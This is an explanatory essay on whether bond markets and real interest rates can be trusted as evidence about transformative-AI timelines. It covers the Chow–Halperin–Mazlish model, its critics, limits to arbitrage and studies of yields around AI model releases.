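# Zach Mazlish on whether the efficient market hypothesis can be trusted on AI timelines

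## What Mazlish and his co-authors claim about bond markets and AI

Zach Mazlish is an economist at the University of Oxford. In January 2023, he and the economists Trevor Chow and Basil Halperin argued that bond prices hold evidence about AI timelines, meaning beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The three wrote that long-term interest rates would have been far higher if investors thought such AI was close. So either it was a long way off, or bond prices were badly wrong and anyone who saw the mistake could profit from it.

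Mazlish and his co-authors take prices from the very large, heavily traded bond market and ask what buyers and sellers must believe about AI. They claim no special insight into where the technology is heading, whereas most AI forecasts come from people who study it to work that out.

### Mazlish and the history of the paper

Mazlish works on macroeconomics, and AI is only part of what he writes about. In November 2024, the Marginal Revolution blog post *J. Zachary Mazlish on median wages under Biden* (2024) ranked his essay on inflation and wages among the year's best economics writing. The essay showed that wages grew no faster under President Biden than between 2012 and 2020 in any part of the income distribution. He has also written with Halperin on why productivity growth slowed. On 2 December 2024, he discussed the wage essay and the AI work on Macro Musings (2024), David Beckworth's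 podcast for the Mercatus Center. About eleven minutes of the episode covered transformative AI's effect on asset prices and the policy problems it raises, and a later part covered monetary policy under very fast growth.

Mazlish and his co-authors have published several versions of the AI argument. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023) first set it out in *AGI and the EMH*, a blog post of 10 January 2023 that defended trust in markets at some length. That November, the same three turned it into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). There they made the claim conditional, writing that rates can forecast transformative AI "to the extent that financial markets are efficient information aggregators". They also put much more work into showing that expected growth moves interest rates.

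By December 2024, "real interest rates" had replaced "asset pricing" in the paper's title, as the abstract in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) shows. The most recent version dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which they revised in July 2026, credit the paper with two qualifications. The first is that uncertainty about the future can push rates down, because worried people save more. The second, in an appendix, is that faster growth need not raise rates in some models, including those with short-sighted consumers and those in which growth brings new kinds of goods. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the paper for its central claim, that either rapid growth or a threat to human survival would raise long-term rates. Both pairs use the 2026 version for its account of AI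 and interest rates. The conditional wording on market efficiency goes back to November 2023.

### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. A saver who earns 5% while prices rise by 3% can buy about 2% more at the end of the year, so the real rate is about 2%. The real rate on a long loan is hard to measure because nobody observes what inflation lenders expect over thirty years. Inflation-linked bonds avoid most of this difficulty because the government raises their payments in line with prices, so their yield is already a real rate. The American version is called TIPS. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use these yields wherever they can, but acknowledge that they also reflect risk and how easily investors can sell the bonds.

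A standard equation, the Ramsey rule, ties the real rate to growth:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate over the same period. ρ (rho) is time discounting, or how much less people value the future than the present, partly because they may not live to see it. σ (sigma) measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time. Mazlish and his co-authors set ρ at 1% and σ at 1, so growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%. They chose 30% because earlier work on AI and growth had used it to define "explosive growth".

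The reasoning behind the equation is that people who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. When most people expect this, would-be borrowers outnumber lenders, and the interest rate has to rise until enough people agree to lend.

The prospect of extinction also raises the interest rate, through ρ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year, and that everyone's income otherwise stays the same. A person who borrows $10 at a zero rate has an even chance of never repaying it, so the expected repayment is only $5. Borrowing remains a bargain until the rate reaches 100%, when the borrower has an even chance of repaying $20 and the expected repayment is $10. The authors prefer bonds to shares as a gauge because both optimism about AI and fear of extinction would raise interest rates, while only the optimism might lift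 a chipmaker's share price.

For extinction risk to raise interest rates, the extinction has to be total or close to it. The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors poor gives people a reason to save more, and economists generally think such risks lower rates.

For the growth half of the claim, the post plots yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against growth over the following years, and finds that higher yields went with higher growth. The authors admit that the periods overlap and that the four economies move together, so the plots contain less independent information than the number of dots suggests. The November 2023 paper provides stronger evidence. It compares changes in real rates with changes in long-term growth forecasts, uses bursts of valuable patents as a source of news about growth, and draws on inflation forecasts from 89 countries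 to build a larger set of real rates. All of this evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary rates. In the post's data the real rate never rose above 5%, so anyone applying the result to 30% growth is relying on the theory.

The evidence on extinction is thinner. Mazlish and his co-authors looked for studies of interest rates and existential risk and found essentially none, so they rely on studies of how individuals behave. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi and people there could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond markets would reflect a risk to everyone at once.

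### What rate the model predicts

Nobody knows when transformative AI will come, so the 31% figure is only an illustration. To get a result they could compare with real yields, Chow and colleagues built a small probabilistic model. The economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, which has some chance of happening each year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is unaligned, meaning that it pursues goals at odds with human values, and humanity goes extinct. Otherwise growth jumps to 30% a year.

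They took the yearly chances of transformative AI from a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, an influential benchmark at the time. Cotra had estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain, and her 2022 update gave 2040 as the median date for transformative AI. Smoothed out, her forecast comes to a 2% chance a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. The model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

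| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Effect on the model's 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about +3 points |
| 50% within ten years (by 2032) | +6.5 points |
| 50% within five years (by 2027) | +13.0 points |

A safe bond pays the same amount in every future, and its price today depends on how much that money would be worth to its owner in each one. If humanity is extinct, the money is worth nothing. If the economy has grown at 30% a year for a decade, people are about fourteen times richer, and with σ = 1 an extra dollar matters to them about one fourteenth as much. So nearly all the bond's value comes from futures in which transformative AI has not arrived, or has only just arrived. As a rule of thumb, the interest rate rises by about the yearly probability of arrival. A 50% chance within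 ten years is roughly 6.7% a year, and the model adds 6.5 points to the rate, while for a 50% chance within five years the figures are about 13% and 13.0 points.

The same arithmetic explains the odd result that the model's predicted rate hardly depends on whether AI turns out well. Moving the chance of misalignment from zero to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

However, the model's rate with no AI is 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual real yield of 1.6%. The authors call this a known fault of such simple models, say that adding precautionary saving would lower the rate, and ask readers to look at the differences between scenarios. That is reasonable for short timelines, because an error of 1.2 points cannot hide an effect of 6.5 or 13 points. It is also hard to believe that investors who gave transformative AI an even chance within ten years would have accepted a yield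 of 1.6% for thirty years.

For longer timelines, a 10% chance by 2043 moves the rate by less than half the model's own error, so the end-2022 yield is very weak evidence of whether investors gave transformative AI a 10% chance, a 20% chance or none. Cotra's forecast falls between this case and the shortest timelines. Three points is a big gap, but the 30-year rate had just risen by two points during 2022, which Mazlish and his co-authors attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. They conclude that investors were not expecting any timeline as short as Cotra's. That is probably right, but it depends more on the model's accuracy than their conclusion about the shortest timelines does.

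### From what investors believe to what is true

The argument so far concerns only what investors believed. To infer from those beliefs when transformative AI is likely to arrive, the authors need the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), which holds that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. Prices can still be wrong under the EMH, and the authors think they almost certainly are, but nobody can reliably tell in which direction.

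The EMH is difficult to test because of the joint hypothesis problem, which the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Showing that a price is wrong requires a model of what the right price would be. If the actual price differs from the model's, either the market or the model may be wrong, and the difference alone doesn't show which.

The problem applies fully to AI and interest rates. A paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which transformative AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen because AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain little, or their labour may even lose value, so they have strong reason to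 keep saving. If Maresca is right, investors could expect transformative AI soon and still accept a low yield without any mispricing.

The 2023 post had anticipated part of this. It argued that prices roughly reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite became extremely rich, their wish to spend early would set the interest rate. It also argued that growth of 30% would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. The first reply assumes that the people who get rich from AI also price safe bonds, an assumption Maresca's model drops. The second has more force against him, since his growth rate of 11% is well short of 30%. But it does not show that the gains would reach enough bondholders, or reach them early enough, to change how much they save.

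Mazlish and his co-authors argue that either markets are right and transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come and real rates are too low. The joint hypothesis problem allows a third possibility, that the link between AI and interest rates is weaker than the Ramsey rule implies. Someone with short timelines can accept this without concluding that bond traders are wrong, but would then have to give up the claim that low rates are a bargain, because that claim depends on the same link.

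Of their two options, Mazlish and his co-authors lean towards trusting the market, but as a prior, a starting assumption that evidence can shift. Their main reason is that they doubt skilled traders would leave so much money unclaimed. Real interest rates affect the price of every financial asset, so if rates should be three percentage points higher, hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of assets are mispriced. They call the result the best outside view then available on AI timelines, meaning the best evidence that does not depend on a detailed account of how the technology will develop. They also call it "only one model among a mixture of models". On that reading, a person with strong technical reasons to expect transformative AI soon should move some way towards longer timelines without having to abandon the technical case.

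Mazlish and his co-authors also accept that the market could be wrong here because of limits to arbitrage, the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting prices. They suggest that readers who think the market is wrong could bet on rates rising, or borrow while rates are low.

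## Theory: would informed traders correct a wrong long-term rate?

### Why a wrong price should not last

If long-term interest rates are three percentage points too low, anyone who knows it can profit by selling long-term bonds now and buying them back after their price has fallen. This selling pushes bond prices down and interest rates up. Informed traders keep selling until the price looks right to them and there is no profit left to make. Economists call this a no-arbitrage argument, where arbitrage means trading to profit from a wrong price. Chow and colleagues consider it "no more radical than supply and demand".

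Because the efficient market hypothesis is so hard to test, they ask instead how fast information spreads, and answer that it spreads quickly for most things. Traders who notice a mistake can make a lot of money. By their estimate, a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by 12% of $17 trillion, or about $2 trillion, with roughly half of the loss on bonds that have more than ten years to maturity. Those are the combined losses of everyone who holds the bonds, though, and a trader would profit only on the bonds they had sold beforehand.

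Halperin, who traded inflation-linked bonds at a hedge fund before his doctorate, gave a more careful version in September 2025 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He said that people who do the hard work of following AI research should expect to earn something for bringing what they learn to the market. So a few experts can beat the market without refuting the efficient market hypothesis. He also stressed that a price depends on the marginal trader, who is undecided between buying and selling, so it need not match average opinion. He thought the marginal trader was probably better informed than most.

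Secrecy could also stop traders from correcting prices, because they can't act on what they don't know. Halperin allowed that if ten people in a basement built transformative AI, told nobody and made no trades, prices would not move until they released it. He thought this unlikely, because AI has developed gradually and largely in public, and because secrets leak. He cited research on coup attempts the CIA organised during the Cold War, which found that shares in companies that stood to gain rose beforehand. The host, Gus Docker, replied that a company can't hide a huge data centre but could more easily hide progress if it automated its own AI research, and Halperin agreed. Secrecy could explain why bond prices didn't reflect a sudden jump at the end, but it is a poor explanation if they failed to reflect a decade of visible progress.

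### Whether bond traders think about AI at all

A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post objected that prices reflect only what traders have thought about. Stock prices predict company profits well because many people study companies for a living, and those who do it well get more money to trade with. The commenter believed that nobody was doing this for transformative AI, and that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no estimates of how AI timelines affect interest rates. The commenter also thought that the rare trader who had made such an estimate would control too little money to affect prices.

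Another commenter answered that it makes little difference whether traders have a low probability in mind or none. If timelines are short, traders are missing a profit either way, and people have good reason to look for important possibilities they have ignored. Mazlish and his co-authors made a similar point in a summary of their replies to feedback. Everyone who thinks they have an edge believes they have noticed something others missed, so the objection would rule out ever betting against a wrong price. They added that some large investors were already thinking about advanced AI. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all areas, within six to twelve years, and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the expectation of superintelligence by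 2047.

These replies show that a correction was possible, but not that anyone had begun one. Wood and Son invested mainly in technology companies, so their example shows that the idea had reached finance, but not necessarily the people who price thirty-year bonds. Other commenters pointed out that staff at the trading firm Jane Street read the same online forums as AI researchers. Someone familiar with the firm replied that it does not make bets on interest rates that might take years to pay off. An employee who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and find a backer with hundreds of millions of dollars.

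Halperin later conceded much of the point about 2023. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier. Banks and consultancies had, on average, barely changed their ten-year growth forecasts since. He also said that interest rates had been most useful as a guide in those early years, because so few people were working on the question. That is hard to reconcile with his first remark, because if few traders had considered transformative AI, the low rates of the time were weak evidence against it. The objection has less force now, since Andrews and Farboodi have found that long-term yields move around the time major AI models are released.

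### How far a small group can move the rate

Suppose that some traders do understand that the rate is wrong. A simple illustration, with invented beliefs, shows how much they could do about it. Most traders think the right long-term real rate is 1.6%, and an informed minority thinks it is 4.6%. Each trader's position depends on how far the market rate is from their own estimate and on how much risk they can bear. Let w be the informed group's share of all the risk that traders can bear, and r the market rate. The informed traders sell bonds in proportion to w × (4.6 − r), and everyone else buys in proportion to (1 − w) × (r − 1.6). The rate settles where sales equal purchases:

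r = 1.6 + 3w

With a 1% share of the market, the informed group raises the rate by 0.03 percentage points. With a 10% share, it raises the rate by 0.3 points, to 1.9%. The informed traders still think that rate is 2.7 points too low, but they don't sell more bonds because they have reached the limit of the risk they can carry. They would need half the market to close half the gap. Halperin similarly describes asset prices as an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth and risk tolerance.

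The group could gain influence in several ways. Informed traders could use leverage, which means borrowing to take larger positions. If they carried three times as much risk per dollar as everyone else, a group with 1% of the money would count for almost 3% of the market and move the rate by about 9 basis points. Profits could also increase the group's share of the money. If its capital doubled every year relative to other investors' capital, its share would rise from 1% to 10% in about three and a half years. Imitation could work faster than either, because traders who copy the group add their own capital.

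In practice, the sums have been small relative to the bond market. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the 2023 post, later started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Halperin said that Aschenbrenner expected interest rates to rise once bond traders took notice of AI, and put the fund's size at about $1.5 billion. That is about 0.01% of the $17 trillion in Treasuries. If traders' capacity for risk were proportional to their money, betting the whole fund against bonds would raise the rate by about 0.03 of a basis point.

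In the forum discussion of the 2023 post, one critic estimated that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s and invested accordingly held less than $1 trillion. A larger pool of investors disagreed and would trade against them. By the critic's rough arithmetic, $1 trillion would move the long-term rate by less than 20 basis points even if all of it went into this one bet. That was unlikely, because most investors with short timelines preferred shares in AI companies, where they expected better returns. The critic compared the situation to the betting markets after the 2020 American election. Well-informed bettors made good money wagering that Donald Trump would not overturn the result, but for a time his supporters bet enough to keep the odds wrong.

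Mazlish and his co-authors replied that government bond markets are far larger than election betting sites, some of which cap each person's stake. The critic noted that the same error had appeared in cryptocurrency markets without caps. Citing the no-trade theorem, Mazlish and his co-authors also argued that prices can move without much trading. If a trader offers to sell only because they know something, a sensible buyer should lower their own estimate instead of buying. When everyone reasons this way, the price moves straight to the informed estimate and hardly anyone trades. A tiny group could then correct the whole market, so the shares in the illustration would no longer matter.

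This reply works better for secrets than for AI timelines. When an insider sells shares, other traders have reason to worry that the insider knows about something like a failed product. The case for short timelines is public, so a bond investor who has heard and rejected it learns little from a believer's wish to sell, and can keep buying. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin observed that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on the belief that another industrial revolution was close. He said bond markets did not seem to reflect that belief with any strong confidence. This is consistent with the illustration if nobody else was convinced, since $50 billion bet against Treasuries would move the rate by less than one basis point. If the link between AI and interest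 rates holds, a low rate is therefore good evidence of what the investors holding most of the money in the bond market expect, but much weaker evidence of what the best-informed investors expect.

### What happens while traders wait

Being right early may not help the informed group grow. Another critic on the forum described the usual process as a loop in which traders who are right make money, place larger bets and attract imitators. If AGI is twenty years away and real rates start to rise only in the last five, the informed traders earn nothing from their bet for fifteen years and give nobody a reason to copy them. A trader who expects nobody else to join next year has little reason to join this year, and others who reason the same way will also stay out.

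Mazlish and his co-authors answered that every trade on a wrong price depends on the price eventually being corrected, and asked critics to explain why this trade was different. The length of the wait is a good answer. Suppose a bet gains 45% when other investors agree that rates were too low. If they agree after one year, the return is 45% a year. If they take ten years, it is about 3.8% a year, compounded and before costs. Halperin puts the historical return on shares at roughly 7% a year after inflation, so an investor who expects to wait more than about five and a half years would do better to earn 7% elsewhere, even if certain of being right in the end.

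The investor also needs enough cash to hold the position until the price corrects. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explain why this is hard even when the correction is certain. In their first example, two nearly identical contracts on German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the cheaper contract, sells the more expensive one and waits for the prices to converge. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay 5,000 marks immediately, and a trader without the cash must close the position at a loss.

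Most traders who do this for a living also use other people's money. Their clients don't fully understand the trades and judge managers mainly by results. Shleifer and Vishny's model expresses this in one equation, here for a fund that has bought an underpriced asset:

F₂ = F₁ − a × D₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁)

F₁ is the money the fund starts with, D₁ is how much of that the manager puts into the trade, and p₂/p₁ is the asset's later price divided by its earlier one. F₂ is what the fund has left. The number a measures how strongly clients react to results. When a is 1, the fund shrinks only by its loss on the trade, and when a is higher, clients also withdraw money after a loss. If a is 3 and a fund invests all of its $100 million before the price falls by 10%, it loses $10 million on the trade and clients withdraw another $20 million, which leaves $70 million. The asset is now an even better bargain,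 but the manager has less money to buy it with.

The clients are acting reasonably, since they cannot easily tell an unlucky manager from a bad one. Because managers know that clients may leave, they hold back some money and do less to correct the price even before anything goes wrong. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that this kind of arbitrage works worst when prices are furthest from where they should be.

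A fund betting against long-term bonds could end up in this position. If yields fell by half a point, the price of a very long bond would rise by roughly 10%, and a fund that had bet all its capital against such bonds would lose about a tenth of it. Yields have so far fallen around AI releases, so the fund could have lost money just as AI news supported its view. Its clients would also have more reason to leave than those in the model, because the manager might be wrong about AI, whereas the price in the model is sure to recover. Some investors avoid this problem. Hedge funds that restrict withdrawals tend to recover faster from a bad year, and people who invest their own money have no clients to lose.

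Halperin accepts that these limits are more severe for trades that take a long time to pay. His example is election betting, where candidates with no real chance can keep implausibly good odds four years before the vote because few people want to tie up their money for that long. He therefore puts more trust in interest rates as evidence against very short timelines, such as the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AGI arrives within a few years. Even so, he told the Future of Life Institute that he was "substantially more bullish" on transformative AI than markets were. His distinction is sensible because if AI is going to transform the economy within three years, other investors should notice by then. The bet should therefore pay quickly, although the winner would have little time left to spend the money.

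### Whether the winnings would be worth having

In April 2023, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum based an argument on this last problem. The critic accepted, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI would either kill everyone or make everyone very rich. Either way, money would be worth almost nothing to an investor afterwards. Interest rates could then rise before AI arrived only if a great many people started to save less or informed investors bet on higher rates.

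Informed investors cannot move interest rates much by saving less. The world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion, and people save between a quarter and a third of global output each year. Even billionaires could not spend enough to make a visible difference, so the critic thought tens of millions of people would have to change their habits. The critic also argued that betting would not work, using the example of a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Its last owner would get no benefit from the money and so would pay nothing for the machine. No earlier owner could then sell it at a profit, so it would be worthless from the start. An informed investor with short timelines would therefore spend a little more, perhaps take more holidays, and leave the bond market alone. On this view, interest rates reflect what well-off American and European savers believe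 more than what experts believe.

The obvious reply is that a bet against bonds pays when other investors change their minds, which can happen years before AI arrives. The critic's machine pays nothing until it is too late, but a trader who has sold bonds can take the profit as soon as their price falls. Nobody has to be fooled, because an investor who buys a bond once the rate has risen to 4.6% gets a fair price.

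The claim that money becomes useless is also too strong for the growth scenario. In Chow and colleagues' model, an extra dollar is still worth about 77% as much to its owner after one year of explosive growth, and about 27% after five. The machine's $100 would arrive on the first day, when it would still have nearly its full value, so even with the model's 15% risk of extinction, a buyer might pay around $85 for the machine. It would be worthless only if extinction were almost certain or people became rich almost overnight.

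The critic had anticipated the reply about timing and called it almost correct. Rates can rise before AI arrives, but they aren't guaranteed to. A bet on higher rates therefore depends on ordinary savers seeing transformative AI coming early enough for the bettor to enjoy the winnings. It also depends on savers responding by saving less, which people who expect AI to take their jobs might not do.

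Mazlish and his co-authors accepted that the bet fails if AI kills everyone before prices can adjust. They argued that anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must both expect a very sudden takeover and be very sceptical of markets. That claim is too strong, because people might refuse even if they expected a year or two of warning. One commenter doubted that many investors would wait ten years for an eight-figure fortune if they then had only three years of normal life to spend it.

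The critic also acknowledged that the starting assumption was unrealistic, since many investors with short timelines think savings will still matter after AGI. Those investors have a good reason to bet but also a reason to keep saving, and the more people who share their view, the less interest rates should rise in the first place.

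## Market data: past forecasts and bond yields since ChatGPT

### What markets have foreseen

Mazlish and his co-authors supported their trust in markets with two cases in which share prices reflected the right answer before it was public. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch. The shuttle programme had four main contractors, and nobody yet knew whose part had failed. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters, ended the day down about 12%, while shares in the other three fell by about 3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed a faulty seal in one of Thiokol's boosters.

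The other case is from 1954, when the fuel used in the American hydrogen bomb was secret. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals. A lithium producer's shares had risen sharply, so he guessed lithium. He was right, and RAND withdrew his paper.

These cases show that prices can reveal facts that only a few people know or can work out. But they were chosen because the market was right, and two successes are little evidence of how often a sudden jump in a share price means nothing. Both questions also had a definite answer that would affect a company's profits within months. The bomb's designers knew what was in it, but nobody in 2022 had that kind of knowledge about when transformative AI would arrive.

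Commenters on the 2023 post offered Covid-19 as a counterexample. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, but American share prices reached a record high on 19 February, then lost about a third of their value by late March. This could mean that investors overlooked a public and fast-growing threat for four weeks, while some amateurs who had followed the case numbers saw it coming. It could also mean that investors were early, because most Western governments had done very little when prices began to fall on 20 February, and the World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March.

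Both readings can be true, since investors may have been slower than the best amateurs and faster than governments. The record high doesn't prove that investors ignored the virus. If they saw a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would cut share prices by a third, prices should have fallen by only about 3%, and good news could have hidden the drop. A four-week delay would hardly matter for a thirty-year bond. But Covid cases were doubling every few days, so doubters soon found out they were wrong, whereas people who doubt short AI timelines can go on doubting for years.

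The link between real rates and later growth is closer to what Mazlish and his co-authors need to show. Their data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, and all end in 2022. This gives about ten separate decades across the four countries. At the twenty-year horizon, they have only Britain and the United States, with one full period each.

They also compared interest rates with growth, neither adjusted for inflation, using up to 70 years of data from 39 countries. The pattern was similar except in Greece, where investors demanded high rates because they feared default. Earlier studies had found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates, but Andrews and Farboodi note that those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The difference matters because high real rates slow the economy in the short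 run, which can hide the long-run link. The evidence from long-term rates is therefore reasonable support for the claim that these rates rise with expected growth in normal times.

### The rise in real rates since 2022

The American 30-year real rate was below zero as late as March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6%. On 31 March 2026, Halperin told the Mercatus Center that it was 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. It averaged 2.62% that month, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By 4 August it had reached 2.96%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

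If AI explained the whole rise of almost 1.4 percentage points, the increase would be slightly more than the paper's model adds for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. It would be far less than the 6.5 points the model adds for an even chance within ten years.

AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though. Halperin attributed most of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thought borrowing by AI companies was probably adding to it, and mentioned a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued to pay for data centres. In August 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) linked the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Four days later, National Mortgage News (2026), in *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest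 in decades*, attributed the rise in yields to fears that political turmoil would bring supply shocks and inflation.

Borrowing by AI companies complicates the argument because it raises real rates even if savers expect nothing unusual. When Meta wants to borrow $27 billion, lenders can ask for a higher rate without having thought about transformative AI. Other changes in the economy can also hide AI's effect on rates. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* finds that weakness elsewhere, including in housebuilding, is offsetting much of the pressure from AI investment for now.

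Even after the rise, real rates don't suggest that investors expect explosive growth. In the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues used their growth data to make a rough growth forecast from real rates, while warning that this took the results "far too seriously". A ten-year real rate of 1.6% pointed to growth of 2.6% a year in the United States, and Britain's rate of −0.2% pointed to 0.7%. Extending the line through those two points to the American ten-year real rate of 2.40% on 4 August 2026 gives growth of about 3.4% a year. That would be very good for a decade, but far below explosive growth of 30%. Halperin accepts that interest rates are too imprecise to show whether investors expect growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

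### How yields move when new models come out

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields changed when news about AI arrived, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. That could be because some outsiders had early access to the models, or because something else was pushing yields down.

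Because a release can also disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, but the changes around the other 13 were small enough to be chance.

Yields move every day, so some falls around release dates are bound to be coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran placebo tests. In one, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and measured the change in yields around them, repeating this 5,000 times. When they looked at 15 trading days on either side of a release and adjusted for having tested many bonds, the probability of a result as extreme as the real one was about 4% for all releases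 and below 1% for the 17 good-news releases alone. With 30 trading days on either side, the probabilities were 13% and 4%.

Random dates are a fair comparison only if companies release models at roughly random times within a year, and they may not, since one company's release can prompt another's. A second test allows for this by keeping the real gaps between releases and sliding the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The evidence is weaker on this test. For the good-news releases, the probability is 3% with the shorter window and 12% with the longer one. The test also leaves out every release after early July 2025, because it needs many months of later bond data.

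Neither test can show that AI caused the falls, because something else might have pushed yields down at the same times. Andrews and Farboodi did find similar results when they controlled for economic surprises and compared the releases with dates such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports. The sample is also small. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and the method for separating them assumes that releases affect yields in similar ways. Leaving out two or three particular releases can make the good-news result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

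The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In a simple model like the one Mazlish and his co-authors use, the falls in yields would mean that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability.

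Both figures are hard to believe. If the yearly chance investors gave to an extreme outcome fell by 2.9 points, it must have been at least 2.9% before ChatGPT, which is higher than Cotra's 2% a year for the period to 2030. As a rule of thumb, such a chance adds about the same amount to the interest rate, so the 1.6% rate at the end of 2022 would have been about −1.3% without AI. The other figure would mean that three years of rapid AI progress persuaded investors to expect much slower growth.

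Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, used much shorter windows of three days, because a lot of unrelated news can arrive over several weeks. They studied r∗, the short-term real rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed, which they estimated from bond prices in four ways. All four estimates had risen by about a percentage point since 2020 or 2021. But around 26 AI release dates, they fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and most of the rest is unexplained. Three days may be too short if investors learn about a model before its release or take weeks to understand it. Still, the result makes it less likely that the falls come only from using long windows, and it doesn't support the idea that model releases have been pushing real rates up.

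Most of the models in these studies are closed, meaning that the company doesn't release the weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) covers 24 closed models and 23 open ones, whose weights anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around the typical closed release and rose by about 10 around the typical open one, so the combined effect of all the releases was close to zero. The rise is less certain than the fall, because in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

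Björkegren's result makes it harder to say that AI progress itself lowers yields, because open and closed models use similar technology. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back, the split that Andrews and Farboodi rely on. The two papers use different samples, both small. If the difference between open and closed models is real, investors may care about who will profit from AI. Open models might spread the gains more widely, or lead more companies to borrow to run their own systems.

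### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Bond yields have moved around many AI model releases, which would be odd if no bond traders cared about them. This weakens the charge that bond traders ignore AI. But yields fall when the simple model predicts they should rise. In September 2025, an economics blogger posted the abstract of an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answered its title question, whether markets believe in transformative AI, with "No". By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously.

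One possible explanation is Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth rises to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Maresca finds a small negative effect on yields for bonds of every length, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

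The Ramsey rule shows how this could happen. With the authors' values, if everyone shared in growth of 11%, the real rate would be 1% + 11% = 12%. Now suppose the gains go to shareholders in AI companies, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds live mainly on wages. If these wage earners expect AI to reduce what they can spend by 1% a year, they would accept a real rate of 1% − 1% = 0%, because they want to save for worse times even though the economy as a whole is booming.

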